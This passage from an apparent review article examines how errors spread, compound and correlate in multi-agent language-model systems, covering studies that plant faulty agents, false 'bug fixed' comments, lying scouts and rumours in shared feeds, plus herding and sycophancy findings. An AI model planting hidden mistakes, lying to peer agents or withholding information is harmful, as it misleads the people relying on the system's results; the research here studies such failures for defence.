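MetaGPT recovered easily from badly formatted requests because the tool returned an error message and the agent tried again. A false statement in fluent prose produces no error message. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found a similar difference in computer code, where syntax errors did less harm than valid code that did the wrong thing. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its instructions to make it add hidden mistakes, or by replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones.

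Larger errors can be easier to catch. When Huang and colleagues raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40 to 60 percent, three of the six systems did better, because other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. Such requests can stop an error from growing, but they don't help with a small mistake that goes unnoticed and ruins the result.

In some cases a planted error even improved the outcome, by up to 12.1 percent. In one example, an agent had already written a faulty line of code when the researchers added another fault below it. Its partner noticed only the planted fault and asked for a correction, but the agent fixed both. But in another example, a false comment that the bug had been corrected led all six systems to accept the faulty code.

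Errors that are easier to check can still do more damage. Performance fell by 22.6 percent on programming, 9.9 percent on mathematics, 5.4 percent on judging the quality of texts, and 4.7 percent on translation. Agents can test code more strictly than a translation, but one mistake they miss can make an entire program fail, while a clumsy phrase barely changes a translation's score. A task score combines two separate quantities, the share of errors that agents catch and the harm done by the rest.

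The drop in performance also depended on how the team was arranged. It was 23.7 percent in one-way chains, 10.5 percent in systems where agents talked to one another as equals, and 5.5 percent in hierarchies, where an agent at the top made the final decision. Huang and colleagues think the hierarchies did best because the top agent could compare several answers to the same question. If so, a hierarchy whose workers each did a different part of the job would not have this protection. The study also tested only two systems of each kind, and the systems differed in more than their arrangement.

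Errors did somewhat more harm when the faulty agent assigned the work. On programming tasks, Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty worker, while MetaGPT scored 22.0 and 26.8, respectively.

Whether agents are allowed to challenge each other's work may matter more than any of this. Huang and colleagues studied a chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester, which normally solved 76.2 percent of the programming problems. Hidden mistakes by the coder cut this to 43.3 percent. When the researchers added a passage to each agent's instructions allowing it to challenge the others' work, the system solved 70.7 percent. In a variant where the researchers altered the coder's messages directly, the same passage raised the result from 40.9 to 72.0 percent. The passage recovered 83 to 88 percent of the loss, so the agents were evidently able to find most of the errors but had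 not been looking for them.

Warnings helped much less in Gong and colleagues' study than in Huang and colleagues'. This may be because Gong and colleagues' receivers had only one chance to answer and could not test the sender's claim, while the tester in Huang and colleagues' chain could run the code and send it back.

Language models can judge the messages they receive, which may give them an advantage over simpler programs. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups with some faulty members and found that groups of language-model agents were more reliable than groups of traditional agents in various network arrangements.

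### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Source of the error | Next agent's job | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Agents' own mistakes in earlier answers | Write a new version | Average unsupported content per answer |
| Yu and colleagues | Planted in the shared input or in one agent's input | Do its part of a larger job | Change in each output, and accuracy |
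| Gong and colleagues | Another agent's own mistake in one message | Answer the same question with full evidence | Right answers that became wrong |
| Jia and colleagues | Planted in instructions, outputs or message routing | Do its part of a larger job | Solved tasks that stayed solved |
| Huang and colleagues | One faulty agent | Do its part of a larger job | Score on the whole task |

Unlike an agent that rewrites an answer, an agent that does the next part of a job usually doesn't see the whole answer or have a reason to look for faults. For example, the analyst in the research team can't work without a figure from the searcher, and can't correct that figure without going back to the source. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Jamshidi and colleagues' falling scores and the heavy losses in MetaGPT.

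The choice of measure can produce just as large a gap from the same data. Gong and colleagues give full results for 92 database questions that the sender got wrong, with both agents running on GPT-4o mini. The receiver got 17 right without the sender's message, but with it got 6 of those 17 right and none of the other 75.

After receiving a wrong message, the agent gave a wrong final answer to 86 of 92 questions (93 percent). But it would have got 75 of the 92 wrong anyway, so the messages lowered its accuracy by only 12 percentage points. Of the 17 questions it could answer correctly alone, it got 11 wrong (65 percent) after receiving a wrong message. This last figure is the closest of the three to a transmission rate, because it alone measures how often the agent gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

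If every later agent had its own evidence and the same 65 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer, the error would survive three handoffs 27 percent of the time, and its chance of survival would shrink exponentially as the chain grew. But the 65 percent estimate rests on only 17 questions, and a question that misleads one agent may well mislead the next, especially if both run on the same model. Gong and colleagues did not test longer chains.

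The models in these studies also vary widely in age, and all are less capable than the best models of late 2026. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4o, from May 2024. Gong and colleagues' usual sender and Llama-3-70B also date from 2024, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than GPT-4o, could finish tasks that take a person about an hour, while GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Even the newer models in these studies, such as GPT-5.3 and the Qwen3.5 models, are well short of that.

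Better models will make fewer mistakes of their own, but the evidence from these studies is mixed on whether they also correct more of the mistakes they receive. GPT-5 overcame planted false statements in MetaGPT about twice as often as DeepSeek-V3 did, but an order not to check weakened its resistance far more. The largest of Yu and colleagues' three models, Qwen3.5-122B, was the most accurate on clean input in every arrangement, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained an error. All five receiving models in Gong and colleagues' study, including several from 2026, abandoned correct answers on at least one set of questions. More accurate senders caused fewer of these reversals because they made fewer mistakes, but their wrong messages could still displace correct answers.

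## Does adding agents multiply the error rate?

Researchers can test whether teams fail more often than single agents by giving both the same tasks, rather than following one planted error through a team. In one such comparison, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported that agents working in parallel without communicating "amplified errors by 17.2x", a widely quoted figure, while teams with an orchestrator kept the amplification to 4.4x. The article summarises a larger study by researchers at Google and several universities.

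The study's failure rates differ by much less than a factor of 17, and its figure of 17.2 is not a ratio of failure rates. If two or three extra agents did make failure 17 times as likely, almost no team would be worth building.

### The experiment

The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds. In a decentralised team, three agents debated with one another for three rounds. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also let the workers exchange some messages directly.

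Each arrangement ran on up to nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The article covers 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, and a later version covers 260. The six task sets are Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst), BrowseComp-Plus (web research), WorkBench (office work), PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft), SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work).

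The researchers meant to give every arrangement the same computing budget, so that a team could not do better just by doing more work. But the published settings do not look equal. A single agent could take at most 10 cycles of thinking and acting, while the three debating agents could take 27 in total and the three workers under an orchestrator could take 45. The hybrid teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used nearly five times as many tokens. Extra computing may therefore account for some of the gains from teamwork, but it is less likely to explain the losses.

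### What the 17.2 measures

The study uses two amplification factors. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's failure rate, and the researchers put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 comes from the trace-level factor, which is meant to capture how much extra computational work results from coordination failures between agents. The researchers estimated this factor by analysing the tokens in the traces, which are the full records of runs, and they define it only in words. It does not measure the number or size of errors, the chance of failure or the share of agents that hold a mistake.

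The 17.2 factor is hard to interpret even as a measure of work. Independent teams averaged 11.4 turns per run and single agents averaged 7.2, so the teams' runs were only 1.6 times as long. The factor must come from comparing some smaller part of the work. It is also strange that independent teams have the highest factor, because their agents exchange no messages and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them.

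Kim and Liu describe the factor differently, as the rate at which one agent's mistake "propagates to the final result". Such a rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and measuring it would require tracking individual mistakes. They also write that errors in independent teams "cascaded unchecked", but these agents never read one another's work, so a mistake can only go straight into the combined answer and cannot pass from one agent to another.

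The 17.2 figure also cannot be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4 percent of the time on the first four task sets, so a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Success rate | Failure rate divided by a single agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
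| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates, which are averages over the first four task sets. Decentralised teams have nearly twice the trace-level factor of centralised ones but succeeded slightly more often. In the researchers' analysis of these four sets, the factor by itself did not significantly predict success, though it seemed to matter more on tasks with many tools. But in the analysis of all six sets, no term that included the factor remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 19 hypotheses.

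In the study's third comparison, of factual error rates, independent teams made 4.6 percent more errors than single agents, a ratio of about 1.05, and the other three kinds of team made 22.7 percent fewer on average. So independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, about 1.2, or about 1.05, depending on the measure.

### Failure rates on different tasks

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On PlanCraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time and an independent team 17.0 percent. Their failure rates were 43.2 and 83.0 percent, a ratio of 1.92. On Finance Agent, a single agent succeeded 34.9 percent of the time and a centralised team 63.1 percent, a ratio of 0.57. The same calculation for all six sets gives these results:

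| Task set | Success rate of a single agent | Failure ratio, independent team | Failure ratio, centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| WorkBench | 62.9% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 0.99 | 1.10 |

The last two rows are the least certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks in each arrangement. If a model solves half of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 percent.

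Kim and Liu attribute the contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft to how well the work divides. A question about a company splits into revenue, costs and comparisons with competitors, which separate agents can research at the same time. A single agent has to research them one by one and tends to cover each thinly.

Making an object in Minecraft doesn't split in this way. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the available materials and a third craft the wall. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the materials, so only the third agent did useful work. Messages between the agents used up turns and tokens that the task needed.

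Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, puts this reasoning into formulas. If a task has k steps that must happen in order and each uses c tokens, a single agent uses k × c tokens. A team uses the same number, plus the tokens needed at every handoff to write and read a message and work out whatever it left unsaid. In Banu's example, an agent fixes a software fault in three steps of 100 tokens each. Splitting the steps among three agents adds two handoffs of 45 tokens each, so the total rises from 300 to 390. A message can at best preserve what the sender knew about its result, and a summary usually loses some of it. The loss can build up, since a later agent may be working from a summary of a summary.

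When no part of the work depends on another, the parts can run side by side, and the total time is that of the longest part plus the time for assigning the work and combining the results. Three 100-second parts, with 25 seconds for assigning and 25 for combining, would take 150 seconds instead of the 300 needed to run them one after another. These formulas describe cost and time, and they imply a higher failure rate only if the team runs out of budget or a message leaves out something that a later agent needs.

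Divisibility may not be the whole explanation. The study's most reliable statistical finding is that teams gain less when a single agent already does well, and the gains tend to disappear once it succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Single agents were above that level on PlanCraft and below it on Finance Agent, so both explanations predict the same results on those two task sets. Neither explanation fits all the results. Single agents scored low on both BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, but centralised teams gained nothing on the first and did worse on the second. With only six task sets, the researchers cannot fully separate the effects of task structure and difficulty.

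### How much can extra agents add?

Under simple assumptions, a team of n agents is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent with one subtask. Banu considers n agents that each do one subtask and get it wrong with probability p. Errors are independent and any error ruins the result, so the formula for a chain of n steps applies and, by the additive bound, the team's chance of failure is at most np. With three agents and an error rate of 10 percent, the team fails 27.1 percent of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent. If a reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls from n times to n(1 − d) times. A reviewer who caught half of them would lower the failure rate in this example to 14.3 percent, or 1.43 times that of one agent.

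The main experiment used teams of at most four agents, counting the orchestrator, so 17.2 cannot be a ratio of this kind. A ratio that high would require at least 18 agents, even if their errors were not independent. Banu warns against estimating n or d from the two published factors, 17.2 and 4.4. Doing so would imply that the orchestrators caught 74 percent of errors, a rate the study did not measure.

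The n-fold limit also compares unequal amounts of work, because the team does n subtasks and the single agent does only one. If the single agent did all n at the same error rate, it would fail as often as the team, and the ratio would be 1. In this model, the chance of failure depends on the number of subtasks, not on how many agents share them.

Adding agents to a fixed task raises the failure rate only if dividing the task creates new opportunities for error, such as handoffs, or makes the parts harder to do. It lowers the failure rate if each agent does its part better than a single agent would, or if the agents catch one another's mistakes. The table of task sets includes examples of both effects.

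The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Both models did better with a few agents than with one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine, while decentralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven. The failure rate therefore fell and then rose as teams grew, which is neither linear nor exponential growth.

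The amount of work did grow steadily with team size. The researchers fitted a curve where the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling the team roughly triples the turns. They fitted it to averages from a few small teams with different arrangements, so it is a weak basis for predictions about large teams.

### Results with newer models

The main study used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025 or earlier, apart from some extra runs with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then repeated the BrowseComp-Plus test with three newer models:

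| Model | Success rate of a single agent | Failure ratio, independent team | Failure ratio, centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Independent teams did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with the two Gemini models, by two and four percentage points, which could be chance. Centralised teams did better than a single agent with all three models. The older models had shown almost no difference between a centralised team and a single agent on the same tasks, so the change favours teams, if anything.

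These runs also tested the researchers' formula for predicting which arrangement would work best. Kim and Liu report that its predictions were correct for 87 percent of configurations that were not used to fit it. For each of the three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 56 percent. But the hybrid teams reached 39 to 44 percent, and in every case both the centralised and the decentralised teams did at least as well. A formula fitted to one generation of models may not work for the next, and the strongest models of late 2026 differ even more from those in the study.

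### How many failures begin with a passed-on error?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of failure in traces, the records of what the agents did. Six experts studied 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then used this list to label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. A trace can have several labels, and the percentages below are shares of all the labels.

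| Category | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

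None of the 14 kinds of failure is "accepted another agent's mistake", so the table cannot show what share of failures begin with a passed-on error. Many of the labels describe things a lone agent can also do, such as repeating a step or acting against its own reasoning. Only three kinds are plainly about information failing to pass between agents: not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information. They make up 9.5 percent of the labels, and most of these concern correct information that never arrived rather than a mistake that was passed on.

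Errors that pass from one agent to another can also be recorded under other labels. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent has read that the username should be a phone number but doesn't mention this, and the logins keep failing. The supervisor's mistake passes to the phone agent, but the researchers labelled the case "information withholding" because they were looking at the missing reply. The two labels for wrong or missing checks, together 17.3 percent, probably cover more cases of this type. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the chain ended with a confident estimate. The paper classes this as inadequate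 checking, although weak evidence also passed from agent to agent.

Some failures come from the system's design. In ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company, the product officer sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow so that the chief executive always had the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4 percent with the same language model.

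The most common errors in failed runs did not necessarily cause the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to agents running on newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps, the most frequent label in Cemri and colleagues' data, appeared in 71 percent of failed runs but also in 59 percent of successful ones, so they are a weak predictor of failure. Wrong checking was a much better predictor, appearing in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. The gap was also large for Kimi K2 (83 against 43 percent) and GPT-OSS-120B (94 against 50 percent). Part of this gap may be automatic, since a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually passed whatever check it had.

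The failure labels are uncertain. In a comparison by Cemri and colleagues, o1 found 77 percent of the failures human experts had marked, and about one in six of its own labels was wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that language models acting as judges can disagree about why a run failed even when they receive the same answer and the same definitions. Faulty runs often finish without an error message, which gives a judge little evidence.

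The shares would also change with the type of system. Cemri and colleagues studied teams whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep private information, and argues that repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations do not arise there in the same sense. Those three problems make up 20.7 percent of Cemri and colleagues' labels. Agents with private information have other problems instead, such as never discovering that another agent has the skill the task needs.

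A larger collection suggests that some often-feared social failures are rare. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed kinds. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category, but a few detailed kinds tended to appear only in samples of hundreds or thousands, including sycophancy (agreeing to please), refusing to revise an answer, and poor sharing of information. As with Cemri and colleagues' list, a rare label doesn't prove that the behaviour behind it is rare.

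The study that reported the 17.2 figure avoided part of this problem by counting the same kinds of error in single agents and in teams. In one kind, called numerical drift, rounding and unit-conversion mistakes accumulate until a figure is more than 5 percent off. Its rate was 21 to 24 percent for single agents, 23 percent for independent teams, 18 percent for centralised and decentralised teams, and 26 percent for hybrid teams. Coordination failures, which only a team can have, were much rarer in centralised teams (2 percent) and decentralised teams (3 percent), but reached 12 percent in hybrid teams, which have more complicated rules. Most of the errors counted were therefore of kinds that a single agent also makes, and an orchestrator or a debate usually made them less frequent.

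## What happens when the agents share the same weaknesses?

A second agent can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Agents often make the same mistake because they run on the same language model, read the same source or follow the same instruction. Such a common-cause error can affect every agent at once without spreading between them.

### Voting on one decision

Suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or all five agents err. The chance of this is

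10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

because there are ten ways to pick the three agents that err and five ways to pick four. If the agents always err together, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as a single agent. If they act as one agent in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the result is the average of the two, 12.9 percent.

| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Half of cases shared | All cases shared |
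|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 20% |

When agents err independently, each extra pair multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by a factor that approaches 4p(1 − p), where p is one agent's error rate. With an error rate of 20 percent, that factor is 0.64, so the chance falls exponentially as the group grows. If the agents are all right or all wrong together in half of the cases, the chance of a wrong majority cannot fall below 10 percent, because they are all wrong in a fifth of those cases.

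Even a small amount of shared behavior matters in a large group. If the agents act as a single agent in only 5 percent of cases, a group of five is wrong 6.5 percent of the time instead of 5.8, a small increase. A group of 21 is wrong 1.1 percent of the time instead of 0.1, about eleven times as often.

In a chain where every agent has to be right, shared errors have the opposite effect, because when agents err in the same runs, more runs have no errors.

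Agents can also fail together because some questions mislead most of them. Suppose each agent is wrong 5 percent of the time on easy questions and 80 percent of the time on hard ones, and a fifth of the questions are hard. The average error rate is again 20 percent. A majority vote among three agents lowers it to 18.5 percent, but the rate rises to 18.9 percent with five agents and returns to 20 percent with 21. Each agent is more likely to be wrong than right on the hard questions, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

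Shehata and Li (2026) report a similar pattern in 36 experiments with 12,804 runs. In groups dominated by related models, adding agents made wrong answers more stable instead of making right ones more likely. They call this a law, but the arithmetic suggests it should hold only where most of the agents would be wrong to begin with.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can still pick the right one despite many errors, as long as the wrong answers differ. If three agents are all wrong in different ways, their disagreement is visible, but if they give the same wrong answer, it looks like strong confirmation.

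*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

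Using models from different companies helped very little on the first set. In the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy have an agreement rate of 60.2 percent if they come from different companies and 62.4 percent if they come from the same one. Accuracy mattered more, with the rate rising by 13.5 percentage points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

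Some of the overlap probably comes from the questions. Many models will pick a wrong option that looks plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on a correct answer that is marked as an error. Kim and colleagues also compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions with human ratings, and found that the models deviated in similar ways. But an odd human rating would make all the models seem to share an error.

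Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. It is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3 percent of them. If they actually agree on 75 percent, the score is 0.28. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

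The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so they cannot show whether the trend has continued.

Neither measure directly shows how far to trust an answer that two agents agree on, because that also depends on how often both err on the same question. Suppose two agents are each right 80 percent of the time. If they err independently and pick among wrong options at random, an answer they share is wrong about 2 percent of the time. If they choose the same wrong option in 60 percent of their joint errors, a shared answer is wrong 3.6 percent of the time. That rises to 7.9 percent if they are also both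 wrong on 10 percent of questions instead of 4 percent.

In Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to practically every one of these. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

### Agreement that confirms nothing

Agents that share a model also make the same choices when they have almost unlimited options, rather than the few in a multiple-choice question. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents wrote short stories on any subject, and several in different runs called theirs "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic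 asked a group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program and ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to one another first.

The consequences can be worse when agents compete for something scarce. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent may have had the same bad idea independently, but crowding also gave them all a reason to ask more often, and this feedback loop may have made the crowding worse.

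Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Different assignments can also lead the same model to different results. In a search for software vulnerabilities, agents that were each given a fixed part of the code found 21 vulnerabilities, while a team of 45 agents that chose where to look and shared a forum found 266. The two groups had only 12 findings in common. The team used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code, which accounts for much of the difference in the totals.

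Agents can also share a weakness because they share information. Anthropic tested this with a design from psychology called a hidden profile. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also knew other facts that together favoured the better one. To succeed, the agents had to mention these other facts and persuade the others to take them seriously.

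Anthropic ran 400 such discussions with each model. About 85 percent ended with a majority for the better option with Claude Mythos 5, compared with 17 to 36 percent with the other Claude models. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the difficulty was in combining the information. If four agents voted by tossing coins, the better option would get at least three votes 31 percent of the time, so some of the models did worse than chance.

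Anthropic doesn't report how the agents would have voted before the discussion, so the results can't show whether it misled them or merely failed to correct a mistake the shared facts had already caused. In studies of people, group members often fail to mention what only they know, or give up once the others seem to agree.

Making agents more sceptical would not necessarily help, because the hidden profile rewards trust in a lone dissenter. Distrusting an unreliable source was useful in a separate Anthropic test, where an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies because the reports overlapped, but most models did worse the more often the scout lied. The accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

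A vote cannot repair a fault in evidence that every voter has read. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents drawing conclusions from a single shared feed accepted a rumour more than half of the time, even when the final answer came from a majority vote or from a judge with access to the original material. Agents may seem independent because they give different explanations for the same conclusion, but every explanation rests on the same unverified connection. This is also why Yu and colleagues' teams lost so much more accuracy from an error in a shared input than from one given to a single agent.

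### Herding

Agents with different evidence can still make the same mistake if they copy one another. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described this process, called an information cascade, in 1992. In a simple version, agents choose one after another between two answers. Each agent has its own evidence, which points to the right answer 80 percent of the time. It also sees what earlier agents chose, but not why.

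An agent does best to follow its own evidence until one answer leads by two choices. That lead outweighs a single agent's evidence, so every later agent makes the same choice and adds no information. Starting from a tie, the next two agents both choose the right answer 64 percent of the time and both choose the wrong one 4 percent of the time. Otherwise they split, and the answers are tied again. The chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by two is therefore 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 5.9 percent.

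This chance of error stays the same however many agents join. A thousand agents that choose in turn are about as reliable as five that vote independently, while a majority of 21 independent voters would be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. Still, it is reasonable for each later agent to copy the earlier ones, because it would be wrong 20 percent of the time if it relied on its own evidence.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, calculate a similar loss for agents that estimate a number and repeatedly average the estimates they receive. If q is the weight of each agent's first estimate in the final average, the group's effective number of independent opinions is 1 / Σq². With equal weights, 100 agents count as 100 opinions. If they form a star around an orchestrator, the orchestrator's first estimate gets half the weight, and the group counts as only about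 four opinions. An orchestrator that asked each worker once and took a plain average would avoid this. Liu and colleagues also prove that if agents attend almost entirely to the most influential source they can see, the effective number can stay below eight however large the group is.

Errors with a common cause impose the same kind of limit, even when agents don't copy each other. If the errors of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.25, averaging the estimates of any number of agents is no more accurate than averaging four independent estimates.

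Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested for herding with 168,480 agents and 13 language models. An AI music generator wrote 48 songs for the experiment. Each agent picked four from a list of the titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents worked without seeing other agents' choices. The model's remaining agents worked in 16 separate groups of 720, where each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

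The separate groups ended up with different favourites. When the researchers split the isolated agents at random into two halves, the halves made nearly the same recommendations overall, so chance alone can't account for the differences between the groups. With 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in a group predicted a song's later popularity better than the choices of isolated agents did. In the groups with ranked lists, this was true of all 13 models.

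The songs had no correct ranking, so the experiment measured how far groups moved from the agents' separate judgments rather than how often they were wrong. Nothing grew exponentially from one agent to the next, because each agent could add at most one recommendation to a song's count. Early choices mattered so much because the counts were small at first, so a few recommendations could put a song ahead.

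In an older experiment with people and real songs, the songs' popularity moved back towards their independent appeal during the second half in 15 of 16 groups. Among the language-model groups with ranked lists, the average change was close to zero. The comparison is rough because the people listened to the music, while the agents only read lyrics.

More capable models herded less. GPT-5's groups with ranked lists departed from independent judgment about as far as the human groups had. But *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that assessed applications in sequence. With larger models, later agents tended to leave the first agent's decision unchanged. This may be because these agents read one another's arguments, and more capable models write more convincing ones, whereas Hashemi and colleagues' agents saw only counts.

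Agents seem to give up right answers more readily than wrong ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had a model answer a question, gave it made-up answers attributed to other agents, and let it answer again. Agreement among the other agents misled the model more easily than it corrected the model's mistakes. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debates among copies of one model often did worse on hard tests than one model working alone.

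*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026), the largest of these studies, followed more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. In contrast to the findings above, discussion made the groups more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence on the others. On political statements, where no answer is correct, opinions often drifted toward the political right. Discussion may help most where a correct answer comes with reasons that other agents can check.

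### Telling a shared fault from a cascade

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes two routes to false agreement, a structural one through shared models and a dynamic one through conformity. The final votes may look identical, but an observer who can rerun the system has several ways to tell the routes apart:

| Test | Shared fault | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agents separately | Many still make the mistake | The mistake becomes rare |
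| Repeat the whole run | The same mistake returns | The outcome often changes |
| Check when each agent first errs | As soon as it meets the same input or task | After it sees the mistake elsewhere |
| Remove or correct one agent's message | Little changes | Agents that depend on the message change |

Running the agents separately is the most informative test. Repeating the group run can mislead, because interaction sometimes produces the same outcome every time. The Copenhagen research group NERDS (2026) describes experiments in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Large groups almost always settled on the same word. In some cases the agents disfavoured that word when they chose alone, so tests of single agents would have predicted the opposite result. The group size at which the outcome became predictable ranged from two agents to about ten thousand,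 depending on the model and the words.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* proposes counting a decision as a cascade if the earlier agents' positions predict it better than the evidence does, a test that doesn't require rerunning the system. But decisions by agents with the same bias would also be counted as cascades, even if the agents never read one another's work, because each one's position would predict the next. The paper has better evidence of influence from a change in wording. When one agent described a figure with a phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents rejected 23 percent more applications than when they received the same data in neutral words.

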